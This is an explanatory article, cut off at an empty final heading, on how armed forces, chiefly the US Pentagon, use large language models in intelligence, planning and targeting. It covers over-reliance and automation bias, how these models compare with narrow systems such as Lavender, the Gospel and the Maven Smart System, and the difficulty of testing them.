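# Military use of large language models for operational tasks and the risk of over-reliance

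## How language models entered military work

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that answers prompts with text. The best-known examples are ChatGPT (made by OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) and Grok (xAI), and many versions also take images and operate other software. Armed forces use them mostly as decision-support systems, which supply information or a recommendation to a person who makes the decision. The fullest public record comes from the United States, where the models have become standard on Pentagon desktops in under two years. They have also been deployed separately on classified networks, but much less is publicly known about that use.

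### What the software does with a prompt

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model runs those numbers through many layers of arithmetic, using its weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model, to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. After "The convoy crossed the", a model might give "bridge" 40 per cent, "river" 30 per cent and thousands of other tokens the rest. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. It repeats this process, called inference, about a thousand times to write a two-page summary. During training, which comes earlier, developers adjust the weights until the predictions fit a huge body of text, then adjust them further towards answers that people rate as helpful.

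A bare language model does not look anything up when it generates text. Its weights carry traces of the training text, so it can often give the correct range of a well-known missile. It will also give a range for a missile that does not exist, in equally confident prose. A fluent statement that no source supports is a fabricated output, often called a hallucination. The bare model also has no access to this morning's reports unless someone puts them in the prompt.

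Retrieval lets a language model draw on an organisation's own documents when it answers a question. The organisation splits its documents into passages and stores, for each one, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the software converts it in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and adds them to the prompt. The model can then cite those passages, which gives the reader some record of which source each statement came from. The US Army's Staff Sgt. Star, a chatbot that tells recruiters which waiver an applicant needs, draws on a curated set of approved Army guidance, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. On a larger scale, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is connecting a library of more than 50,000 defence policy documents to the department's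 main AI portal.

Retrieval can still fail if the search misses the relevant passage, the passage is wrong, or the model misstates it. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reported that some service members worried about wrong passages when the portal launched, because it drew by default on stored Google search results.

An agent is a model that calls tools over several steps. The user sets a goal, and the model produces a request in a fixed format, such as a database query. Ordinary software runs the query and adds the result to the prompt. The model then produces the next request, and the process repeats until there is a final answer or the agent reaches a limit. An error in one step can affect later steps. If each step is correct 95 per cent of the time and no errors are corrected, a ten-step task succeeds about 60 per cent of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). Real agents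 sometimes recover from errors, so this calculation is only a rough illustration of the risk.

Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, gave two military examples at a conference in November 2026. According to MeriTalk, he said an agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, and another cut the time for a spot report, a short message about something just observed, from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These are the builder's own figures, and they measure only time saved, not the accuracy of the reports.

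### Where the models enter the work

Intelligence reporting begins with collecting material such as intercepted messages, imagery, interviews and newspapers. Analysts translate and sort the material, compare accounts and write a judgement, and a reviewer decides whether to release it. Language models fit in the middle of this process, where the volume is greatest. In March 2026, an unnamed source familiar with Claude's military capabilities told CBS News for *How the military is using AI in war* that Claude's main task was sifting through and summarising large amounts of intelligence reports. The Pentagon had not said exactly how it was using the tools.

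For targets that may soon move, US doctrine divides the targeting cycle into six steps: find, fix (establish the position), track, target (choose a weapon and get approval), engage, and assess (judge the result of the strike). A language model can collect every report that mentions a building, draft the target file, or compare the file with a list of protected sites. A commander with the legal authority approves the strike, usually with a military lawyer's advice. The CBS source described targeting as still human-driven, and Anthropic's terms of use required that people make any decision on a military target.

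In planning, a staff studies the mission and drafts several candidate plans, called courses of action. It tests them against an imagined enemy and compares them. The commander chooses one, and the staff writes the order. A language model can draft the candidate plans, summarise the comparison or put the order into the required format.

In all three kinds of work, the model is used near the beginning, before the person with authority gets involved. A commander approves a target file that others assembled, or picks from three plans that others wrote. If a model's summary left out the only report of a family living in the building, the approving officer would see no sign of the family in that summary. Approval is a real check on the material that reaches the approver, but a much weaker one on information omitted earlier.

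### Relying on a model too much or too little

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output more often, or with less checking, than its accuracy and the stakes warrant. A clerk who only skims a travel form that a model filled in is probably doing nothing wrong, but a targeting officer who only skims a model's summary of who lives at an address is over-relying on it, even if the summary turns out to be correct.

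Automation bias is the narrower tendency to let an automated recommendation replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. Suppose an analyst normally reads a day's intercepts before judging whether an enemy brigade is withdrawing. She shows automation bias if she reads in a model's summary that it is withdrawing and never opens the intercepts. In Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology urged service members not to default to a machine's judgment.

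Over-reliance can lead to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output, as when an artillery unit fires on a grid reference that a model copied incorrectly from a report. An error of omission is missing something because the system did not flag it, as when an overnight digest leaves out a report of mines on a road and the staff, having seen no warning, sends a convoy down it. Omissions are harder to trace afterwards because every line of the digest may have been true.

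People also sometimes reject automated advice that is correct, or more accurate than their own judgment, which is called algorithm aversion. A supply officer who caught a model in one mistake last month might go back to estimating fuel by hand, even though the model's forecasts have been more accurate than hers. Ignoring a tool with a bad record is prudent, so distinguishing aversion from prudence, or over-reliance from justified trust, requires knowing how accurate the tool is at that particular task.

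### Adoption in the United States

Claude was the first large language model to reach classified American networks. In November 2024 Anthropic, the data-analytics company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business announced that they would offer it to US intelligence and defence agencies. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) explained that Palantir's part was essential because it already had approval for classified operations. As late as March 2026, CBS News described Claude as the only large-scale AI system to have operated on the Defense Department's classified systems.

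In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The official notice mentioned agentic workflows for national security missions, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. More detail emerged only after a freedom-of-information lawsuit produced over 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which drew on those papers, the companies had agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

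The Pentagon could give the companies test datasets and briefings on missions and threats. The companies would brief officials on how their models performed, join tabletop exercises and forecast the risks of their own products. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that having the companies forecast those risks was a conflict of interest. That seems right, at least where the Pentagon has no other forecast.

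The Intercept published a version of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon that called for models with "minimal refusal rates" in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). A government lawyer first confirmed the document as the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI and the Pentagon say that it was a draft and that the final text has no such wording, but neither gave The Intercept that text. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the language and the company rejected it, so the Pentagon did ask for such models, but there is no proof that it got them.

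GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal for ordinary staff, opened on 9 December 2025. The Defense Department, which President Trump has named the Department of War by executive order, announced it in *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). The portal began with a government version of Gemini, cleared for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. In a message quoted in Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the whole workforce to use AI every day and to treat it as a "teammate".

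A month later, Hegseth made this part of the department's strategy in an "AI-first" memorandum issued on 9 January, which set up seven priority projects (Department of War, 2026). One was GenAI.mil itself, which was to give three million people access to leading models "at all classification levels". Another, Agent Network, was to develop agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" ("kill chain" is another name for the targeting cycle). The phrase describes a goal and is not evidence that agents were already doing this work.

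In the memorandum, Hegseth also called for new models to be in service within 30 days of their public release and for contract language permitting "any lawful use" to be in place within 180 days. He tied future funding mainly to measures of usage and mission impact, and exercises without meaningful use of AI could have their funding reviewed. He said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

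Oversight did not grow as fast as military use of the models. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the Pentagon's responsible-AI office had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026. It also found that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete in April, Military Times reported.

The US Department of War signed an agreement with OpenAI for classified networks on 27 February 2026, as its talks with Anthropic collapsed over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Intercept found that the amended contract provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside military users, including at combatant commands, which run US operations by region or function. On 1 May the department announced deals with eight companies in *Classified Networks AI Agreements*: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia,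 Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some reports count seven because Oracle joined later that day (Breaking Defense, 2026).

ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that both cleared the same security level as Gemini, so the portal remained unclassified. The Department of War described ChatGPT Mil as a tool for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

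Other militaries are also acquiring or researching language models. In April 2025, NATO's military headquarters announced that the alliance had bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform for combining battlefield data. The announcement listed language models among the system's functions. In a 2024 paper, Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a military question-answering model they had built on Meta's openly available Llama. They did not say whether any unit used it.

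### Access and use

The Pentagon's user counts have risen steadily, but officials have not always counted the same thing. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* claimed over one million unique users after two months, and the department claimed 1.3 million by May. In June its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said 1.5 million people were "using AI every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026).

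Michael's deputy James Mazol was more careful on 22 September, saying that 1.7 million people had used the portal and that perhaps half a million used generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Half a million is a third of the daily number Michael had given three months earlier. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher total than Mazol's from a top defence official. Either the 1.7 million was already out of date or the officials were counting different things.

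Even accurate usage figures would reveal little about operations. BGR reported that early users praised GenAI.mil for writing memos, slides and award packages. Some staff also use AI because they are ordered to. One official told Vincent (2026), for *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that staff could not bring him a product unless they had run it through AI at least once. The department claims that the portal has hundreds of thousands of agents, but another official told Vincent that he could not build agents there. The word "agent" may cover anything from a saved set of instructions to software that runs a task from start to finish.

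Most sensitive intelligence and targeting work takes place on classified networks, and the public evidence about it consists largely of contracts and unnamed sources' accounts to reporters. A contract shows what the military is allowed to use, but not whether a model shaped an operation. To show that, an investigator would need the prompt, the output, the staff product that incorporated the output, and some sign that the decision-maker relied on it. Suppliers may not have those records either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in one American airstrike in the Iran war, according to The Intercept.

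## How language models differ from narrower military AI systems

As far as outsiders can tell, some of the most widely reported uses of AI in war have involved narrow systems rather than language models. Lavender and the Gospel, which Israel has used in Gaza, each appear to do one limited task and produce a fixed kind of output. Software that finds vehicles in satellite images or sorts aircraft on a ship's radar is narrow in the same way. A language model takes almost any question and answers it in prose, which makes it useful for many more jobs and much harder to test.

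| | Image detector | Rule-based air defence | Person-scoring system | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | An image or video frame | Radar tracks and transponder replies | Records of calls, contacts, addresses | Any text that fits in the prompt, often images |
| What comes out | Boxes, each with a label and a score | A category or alarm for each track | A number for each person | Text on any subject |
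| How testers check it | Images that people have labelled | Scripted tracks, including borderline ones | People whose status is already known | Sample questions that experts grade |
| Typical failure | A tractor labelled as a launcher | An aircraft that no rule anticipated | A civilian whose habits resemble a militant's | A false or missing statement in a readable report |
| What a user can check | The picture | The track and the rule that fired | The intelligence behind the score, given time and access | The cited passages, if there are any |

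Air defence is the simplest case because people wrote the rules. A rule might mark a track as hostile if it approaches above a set speed and sends no friendly or civilian transponder reply. Engineers can test tracks just below and just above that speed to see whether the alarm changes. After a false alarm, they can check the log to see which rule fired. People can still override a correct output with a wrong judgement. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the Aegis system had correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian before the USS Vincennes shot it down in 1988.

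### Counting a detector's errors

An image detector learns from examples, so nobody can look up a rule that explains why it boxed one truck and ignored another. Testers can still count its errors. They cut images into tiles, have people mark which tiles contain a vehicle, and compare those marks with the detector's alerts. Four quantities matter:

- Sensitivity is the share of tiles with a vehicle that the detector flags.
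- The false-positive rate is the share of empty tiles that it flags anyway.
- Prevalence is the share of all tiles that contain a vehicle.
- Precision is the share of alerts that are right.

The first three determine the fourth:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose sensitivity is 90 per cent, the false-positive rate is 1 per cent and prevalence is 0.5 per cent. Of 100,000 tiles, 500 contain a vehicle, and the detector flags 450 of them. It also flags 995 of the 99,500 empty tiles. Only 450 of the 1,445 alerts, or about 31 per cent, are therefore correct. The supplier could still truthfully advertise the detector as 99 per cent accurate, because it classifies about 99 per cent of all tiles correctly.

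Most of those false alerts occur because so many tiles are empty. Over a tank park where a fifth of the tiles contain a vehicle, about 96 per cent of the same detector's alerts would be correct. A user who knows the sensitivity and the false-positive rate can repeat this calculation for a new area only if the new images resemble the test images. Snow, camouflage or a different camera angle can change both rates.

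Suppliers often advertise the amount of training data. The South Korean Cheongeom anti-tank missile reportedly uses an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 image frames. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) calculated that this would make less than ten hours of film and asked whether it was enough for a weapon. The comparison is a little unfair, because well-chosen still images vary far more than consecutive frames of film, and they accept that the developers probably chose the images with care. Still, only error rates on realistic test images could show whether the training data was sufficient.

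### Lavender and the Gospel

In April 2024 the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Lavender had given almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and that its list of potential targets had at one point included as many as 37,000 people. Their investigation was based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Fortune (2024) noted that none of the sources was named and that it could not verify their claims. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded from the reports that military officers set the score above which a person could become a target. Lowering that threshold makes the list longer without any change to the software.

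The best technical clue to how Lavender works is a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, about a tool for "finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes that this tool was Lavender or was built on the same technology. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, which trains an algorithm on a group of people the military already suspects (the positives) and a much larger group whose status is unknown (the unlabelled). The algorithm looks for features that the suspects share, then searches for them in everyone else. A 2021 book by the unit's commander suggests that these features might include sharing a chat group with a suspect or repeatedly changing phones or addresses, though people who have fled their homes also change phones and addresses.

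This method makes errors hard to count. A tester can check whether an image detector has wrongly flagged an empty field by looking at the picture. But when Lavender flags someone from the unlabelled group, the training data doesn't show whether that person is an undiscovered militant or a civilian. To estimate the error rate, someone would have to investigate a sample of the flagged people by other means.

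Emelie Andersin, a legal scholar at Leiden, instead describes supervised learning in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*. The training data for supervised learning normally include labelled examples of members and non-members, so testers could estimate the false-positive rate directly. The researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak agree with Human Rights Watch in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*. Outsiders cannot settle the question because the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have not allowed access to the systems (Sylvia, 2025).

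The +972 sources also said that about one identification in ten was wrong. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) rightly stresses that no independent body had audited this figure. If it applied to the whole list of 37,000, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. In a population of roughly two million, that would be a false-positive rate of just under 0.2 per cent, so the error rate looks very different depending on whether it is measured against the list or the population.

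Either figure also depends on who counted as a militant. The training data reportedly included some civil defence workers. If the military had labelled such a worker as a militant, a test against those labels would score the mistake as correct. Andersin cites sources who said that the military later loosened its criteria for a "Hamas operative" and had no mechanism to detect mistakes. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise found no sign of a process for correcting the model once it was in operational use. If these accounts are right, an error rate measured early in the war would soon have been out of date.

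The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. According to RUSI, it reportedly draws on drone footage, intercepted communications, surveillance data and the movements of people and groups. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli military chief, said that it produced 100 targets in one day during the May 2021 operation in Gaza, compared with about 50 per year previously. These figures are for proposed targets, not strikes. Errors are also hard to count because a strike on a suspected weapons store may destroy the evidence of what was inside.

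The IDF rejects much of this reporting. In a statement that it updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls Lavender a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence, and says that a person's inclusion cannot be the sole basis for an attack. According to the IDF, the Gospel only suggests objects for an analyst to research. The analyst must then examine the suggestion independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander decides on the strike. An earlier IDF statement, quoted by Dawn, described the Gospel's role in stronger terms, referring to automatic tools that "produce targets at a fast pace".

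The sharpest dispute is over how carefully people checked the outputs. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person, just to make sure that the target was male, according to the extract in Longreads (2024). Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting, think the early claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. Both accounts could be true, since a low threshold produces a long list, which encourages haste. The IDF's statement sets out the procedure, so it does not refute the officers' accounts of what they did in practice, but six unnamed people cannot establish how a whole army behaved. The Jerusalem Post, relaying a Washington Post investigation, reported that senior IDF figures had debated whether the technology's recommendations received enough scrutiny.

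### Why a written assessment has no single error rate

A commander might ask a language model to write a two-page assessment of whether an enemy brigade is about to withdraw. There is no established correct answer to check the assessment against. Two good analysts could read the same reports and disagree, and the brigade might stay for reasons nobody could have known when the model wrote it.

The assessment also contains many separate claims. If it has 20, each with a 98 per cent chance of being right, and errors occur independently, the chance that the whole assessment is correct is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. The error rate is therefore 2 per cent per claim and about 33 per cent per document. Neither rate distinguishes a wrong date from a wrong hospital location or counts a report that the model left out.

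A language model's answer can also depend on how a question is worded, and even the same prompt can produce different answers. "Is the brigade withdrawing?" and "What evidence is there that the brigade is withdrawing?" may produce different assessments from the same reports, because the answer to the second may list only supporting evidence. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that small changes in input can substantially change a statistical system's output, Military Times reported. Detectors have this weakness too, but testers can list the likely changes in light, angle and weather, whereas they cannot list every way a staff might phrase a question.

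Language models' errors are also slow to find. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors often take the form of plausible but false outputs instead of obvious failures. A person can see in a second that an image-recognition system has wrongly drawn a box around a tractor, but a specialist has to check each claim in a fluent assessment against a source to find a false one.

A language model produces true and false sentences by the same calculation, so nothing in the prose reliably marks the false ones. Wood and colleagues make this point by arguing that every output is a fabrication, and that many just happen to be true. Their use of "fabrication" is too broad, because testers need the word to separate unsupported claims from supported ones.

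### What this means for testing and for inquiries

Testers can avoid much of the difficulty by narrowing the task. "List every grid reference in these 40 reports" has a right answer, so testers can measure a language model's precision and sensitivity on it as they would a detector's. Document search is similar. GAMECHANGER, a Pentagon tool for searching policy, uses a language model mainly to find documents and much less to write text. Wood and colleagues think this limited role avoids many of the usual problems. They are more worried about models that paraphrase policy, since replacing a legal term with a near-synonym can change what a rule requires.

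Open-ended work is more laborious to test. Testers would take real questions from the staff, word each one several ways, and run each wording more than once. Specialists would then split the answers into claims and mark each as supported, contradicted or untraceable. To count omissions, they would also need a list of facts that any adequate answer must include. They would separately count errors serious enough to change a decision. Each resulting error rate would apply to one kind of task and one kind of source material.

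Finding rare errors takes a lot of specialist time. If one in 1,000 answers contains a serious error, testers need to grade about 3,000 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. At an hour per answer, that is more than a year and a half of full-time work for one specialist. Testing on that scale would be hard to fit into Hegseth's 30-day target for fielding new models, and results from an old model do not necessarily apply to its successor.

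A test of the model alone would also miss how people use it. At the September hearing, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn called for tests under realistic time pressure that also check whether operators can interrupt a system. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wanted the Pentagon to review actual operations to find out whether AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets. Such reviews would help with narrow systems too, since battlefield conditions rarely match the test data.

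After a bad strike, investigators may need to reconstruct how a system reached its recommendation. With a rule-based system, they can replay the recorded track and see the same rule fire. With an image detector, they can run the saved image through the saved model weights and normally get the same bounding box, though not a readable reason for it. To reproduce a score given to a person, they need a copy of the database as it stood that day, and the IDF says it regularly updates the Lavender database.

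To reconstruct how a language model produced an output, investigators need the exact prompt, any retrieved passages, the model version and the settings, as well as every tool call if the model worked as an agent. Even then, a second run may give a different answer. Asking the model why it wrote a sentence does not solve the problem, because its reply is newly generated text rather than a record of the original calculation. Chapa told the hearing that reconstruction can become harder as systems become more complex.

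Language models are also easier to use for tasks that nobody has tested them on. Unlike a vehicle detector, a chatbot can answer a question about a ship's cargo, and it does so in the same tone it uses for a question about leave policy. An analyst reportedly used one to help write a US intelligence report that falsely flagged a Chinese ship as carrying nuclear-weapons components. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, observed in The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* that a chatbot, unlike a specialised targeting tool, was not designed for that work.

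Armies can also misapply narrow systems, for example by using a detector trained on desert images over a forest, or by treating a ranking as a list of approved targets. But the tested purpose of a narrow system usually fits in one sentence, so an inspector can compare it with the actual use.

### The case for naming the system

*Stop Saying "AI"* uses such differences to argue about how people should debate military technology. Wood and colleagues start with the defence analyst Paul Scharre's observation that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a railway. They then survey military systems and show that an objection to one often doesn't apply to another. Bias based on people's appearance is a serious concern with facial recognition from Clearview AI, which has offered its services to Ukraine. That concern hardly applies to software from Primer that translates and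 summarises intercepted Russian speech, where the danger is that a poorly trained system will treat a harmless local expression as suspicious.

The main question about a missile that can find its target after losing its radio link is whether it is reliable. A system that recommends targets also raises the question of whether people will let it decide who lives or dies. Wood and colleagues conclude that anyone who criticises, defends or regulates "military AI" should name the system and its task, and avoid the general term wherever possible. They warn that people will otherwise misunderstand each other and governments may write unworkable rules.

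The argument works well against applying evidence about one type of system to another. If officers approved Lavender's suggestions in seconds, that is a reason to worry about hurried review elsewhere, but it does not show how often a chatbot that summarises intercepts makes mistakes. Journalists have confused the types of system. For example, the introduction to Woodcock and Rehak's interview describes Lavender as detecting people, vehicles and other objects in real time, which is what an image detector does, but Woodcock then describes a risk score for each person.

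The argument has limits as a guide to regulation. Commanders must distinguish civilians from combatants whatever software they use, and a requirement to keep records makes sense for every type. Feldstein said at the hearing that if commanders have already decided how much civilian harm is acceptable, the machine works within that limit. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that whether a use is permissible usually depends more on its context than on the system, though they leave that subject aside. "Language model" is also a broad label, covering both a search tool and a chatbot that drafts target files.

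### Products that combine both kinds

Narrow systems can be less transparent than a sharp contrast with language models suggests. Human Rights Watch criticises machine-learning systems for not showing how they arrive at their outputs, and that criticism applies to detectors and to systems that score people. A language model with retrieval can be easier to check, because the software can place a source passage beside each claim, whereas a score of 83 on its own gives an analyst no source to check. Some narrow products may also supply sources. The IDF says that analysts examine the sources behind each of the Gospel's suggestions.

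A cited passage helps only if it supports the claim and somebody reads it. Intrafind, which supplies the German armed forces with a document tool called iFinder, claims its chatbot cannot hallucinate because it works from validated data. Wood and colleagues call this almost certainly false, since a model can misstate an accurate document.

Many products combine language models with narrower AI systems. Palantir's MetaConstellation combines satellite, radar and other data. According to Wood and colleagues, it uses computer vision to find and track objects, language-processing software to analyse text, and rules set by the user to trigger alerts. Palantir says that users can also ask it questions in plain English. The company's Maven Smart System also combines several kinds of software. In such products, some components are narrow and others are general, and an error can arise in any of them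 or when one passes its output to the next.

Suppose the detector from the earlier calculation flags three objects as missile launchers. On average, only about one of the three alerts would be right. The product stores the alerts in a database, and a language model later turns them into the sentence "Three launchers are north of the river." The model has reported the database entries correctly, but the reader can no longer see that most of them are probably false alarms. A test of the language model might find no error, even though a test of the detector would reveal its low precision. To catch the problem, testers have to follow a sample of images through the whole product and compare the final sentences with what was on the ground.

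## Intelligence analysis and targeting

Before a strike, information passes through several kinds of software and many people. Suppose a signals unit records a phone call in which a driver says he will take "the long ones" to a warehouse by the river that night. A language model would help far more with some steps in processing this call than with others.

### From a phone call to an assessment

Militaries collect intelligence mainly with antennas, cameras and databases. When they intercept a phone call, for example, a receiver records it and a database stores it with the time, the phone numbers and a rough location. A language model can list questions that existing reports don't answer, which may suggest what to collect next. Officers decide whom to listen to and whether the law allows it.

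Armed forces collect far more data than people can examine. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, some American drones in Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock and nobody watched the footage. Image-detection software now does much of the initial review.

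Speech-recognition software transcribes the phone call, and a language model translates the transcript. The model can also offer several readings of "the long ones", which might be rockets, drainpipes or planks. A database can supply earlier translations of the same speaker, but a linguist who knows the dialect has to decide which reading the words support. If the translation uses the word "rockets", everyone who handles it afterwards will start by assuming that the speaker meant rockets.

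An analyst then searches for anything else about the warehouse. A database works better for exact matches, such as the same phone number or grid square. A language model helps when the wording varies, because it can find a report about "the old cement store on the east bank" that never uses the word "warehouse". The analyst chooses the questions and decides when to stop looking.

If a search returns 60 reports, a language model can condense them into a page, whereas a database can only list, sort or count them. A source told CBS News that Claude's main task included summarising reports in this way and finding patterns across them. The analyst decides which of the 60 to read in full.

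Linking the phone call to other sources is mostly database work. Software matches records by place, time and phone number, and a detector may find two lorries in a satellite image of the yard. A language model can flag that an informant's account and the call seem to describe the same trip, or that they disagree about the day. The analyst must work out whether the two sources are independent. If the informant heard the story from the driver, there is only one source, and a summary claiming that two sources agree would be misleading.

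Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, said in March 2026 that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. The figure is rough and comes from an advocate of the new software, but it explains why armies wanted help with gathering data first.

Software can combine data only from the databases it can access. The US military's main target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its automated successor is years behind schedule, and at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database. Investigators found this gap after the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. A language model connected only to the official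 database would also have lacked any information held only in the unconnected ones.

An analyst judging whether a warehouse holds weapons can use a language model to draft the judgement, list innocent explanations for the lorries parked there, or write the case against her view. An object detector can count the lorries but cannot determine their purpose. The analyst chooses the conclusion, states how confident she is and signs the assessment.

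### From an assessment to a strike

Nomination means proposing a site, such as a warehouse, as a target. A language model can assemble the evidence into the standard file, while databases supply the coordinates, the record of the building and the list of sites that forces must not strike. A detector can show whether vehicles are there today. An officer decides whether the evidence justifies a nomination. US doctrine also has an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the underlying intelligence.

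Ranking involves deciding which targets matter most, which depends on the commander's aims, and finding a suitable aircraft or missile for each one. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, a user compares the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. Ordinary software does this arithmetic well and gives the same answer each time. A language model can explain the options in prose or suggest an order of priority from the target files, but the order may change with the wording of the request. The commander sets the priorities and chooses between the options.

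Approving a strike is mainly a human job. In British doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike the target, and a policy adviser considers whether it should (Summers, 2026, *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*). A language model can retrieve the relevant rules or summarise the estimate of civilian harm. Workflow software sends the request up the chain of command and records who approved it. The commander still has to weigh questions that no rule settles, such as whether a lawful strike would anger a neighbouring government whose help is needed to end the war.

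Summers wants allied governments to agree which judgements must remain human before they fully integrate AI systems, since changing a working targeting process later would be harder. He also argues that earlier weapons carried out decisions that people had already made, while AI now "reaches the verdict itself". This overstates AI's role in the steps above, in which an officer can still reject the nomination, but his proposal does not depend on that claim.

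After the strike, staff assess the damage. Computer vision can compare images from before and after and mark a collapsed roof, but the collapse is not evidence that the warehouse held rockets. A language model can search new intercepts for mentions of the warehouse and draft the report, and a database stores the result with the target's record. An analyst decides whether the strike achieved its purpose, whether it harmed anyone nearby and whether to recommend another strike.

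### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon's Maven Smart System combines most of these steps in one product. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to get AI to its forces, beginning with software that detects objects in drone video. A week into combat trials, the software was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

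Google was an early partner in Maven but left in 2018 after employees protested. Palantir took over as the main industrial partner and now supplies the platform on which the Maven Smart System runs. Maven is the wider programme, which also builds image detectors, and the Maven Smart System is the software staff use to see and work with the results.

Much of the system was developed during Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises run by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, counted at least 21 software and AI companies that took part. They worked in 90-day cycles, each tied to a military exercise in which soldiers tested the new version. When bad weather made a detection algorithm less accurate, the soldiers noticed and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. This is a good example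 of people checking a system properly, though they had the developers at hand and were looking for faults.

The current system has several layers:

- Data feeds bring in satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepts and documents. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was drawing on 179 sources in 2024, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.
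- Image detectors mark possible targets with a yellow box, and analysts confirm or correct the labels.
- A shared map shows those detections alongside friendly forces and other information.
- Workflow software carries a target from nomination to approval and on to damage assessment, and a recommendation algorithm ranks the weapons available.
- A language-model layer answers questions and works with documents.

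Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff had previously used eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand. Using a single product saves time and removes copying errors. But staff also lose a chance to notice a detector's error before it reaches a strike request, because they no longer have to retype the data.

The Maven Smart System reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it now has roughly 80,000, but that figure is an extrapolation from Palantir's own claim that the number doubles every six months. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the system a programme of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget. The department has since requested $2.3 billion for it and a related battle-management platform in the 2027 financial year.

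### What the 18th Airborne Corps comparison measured

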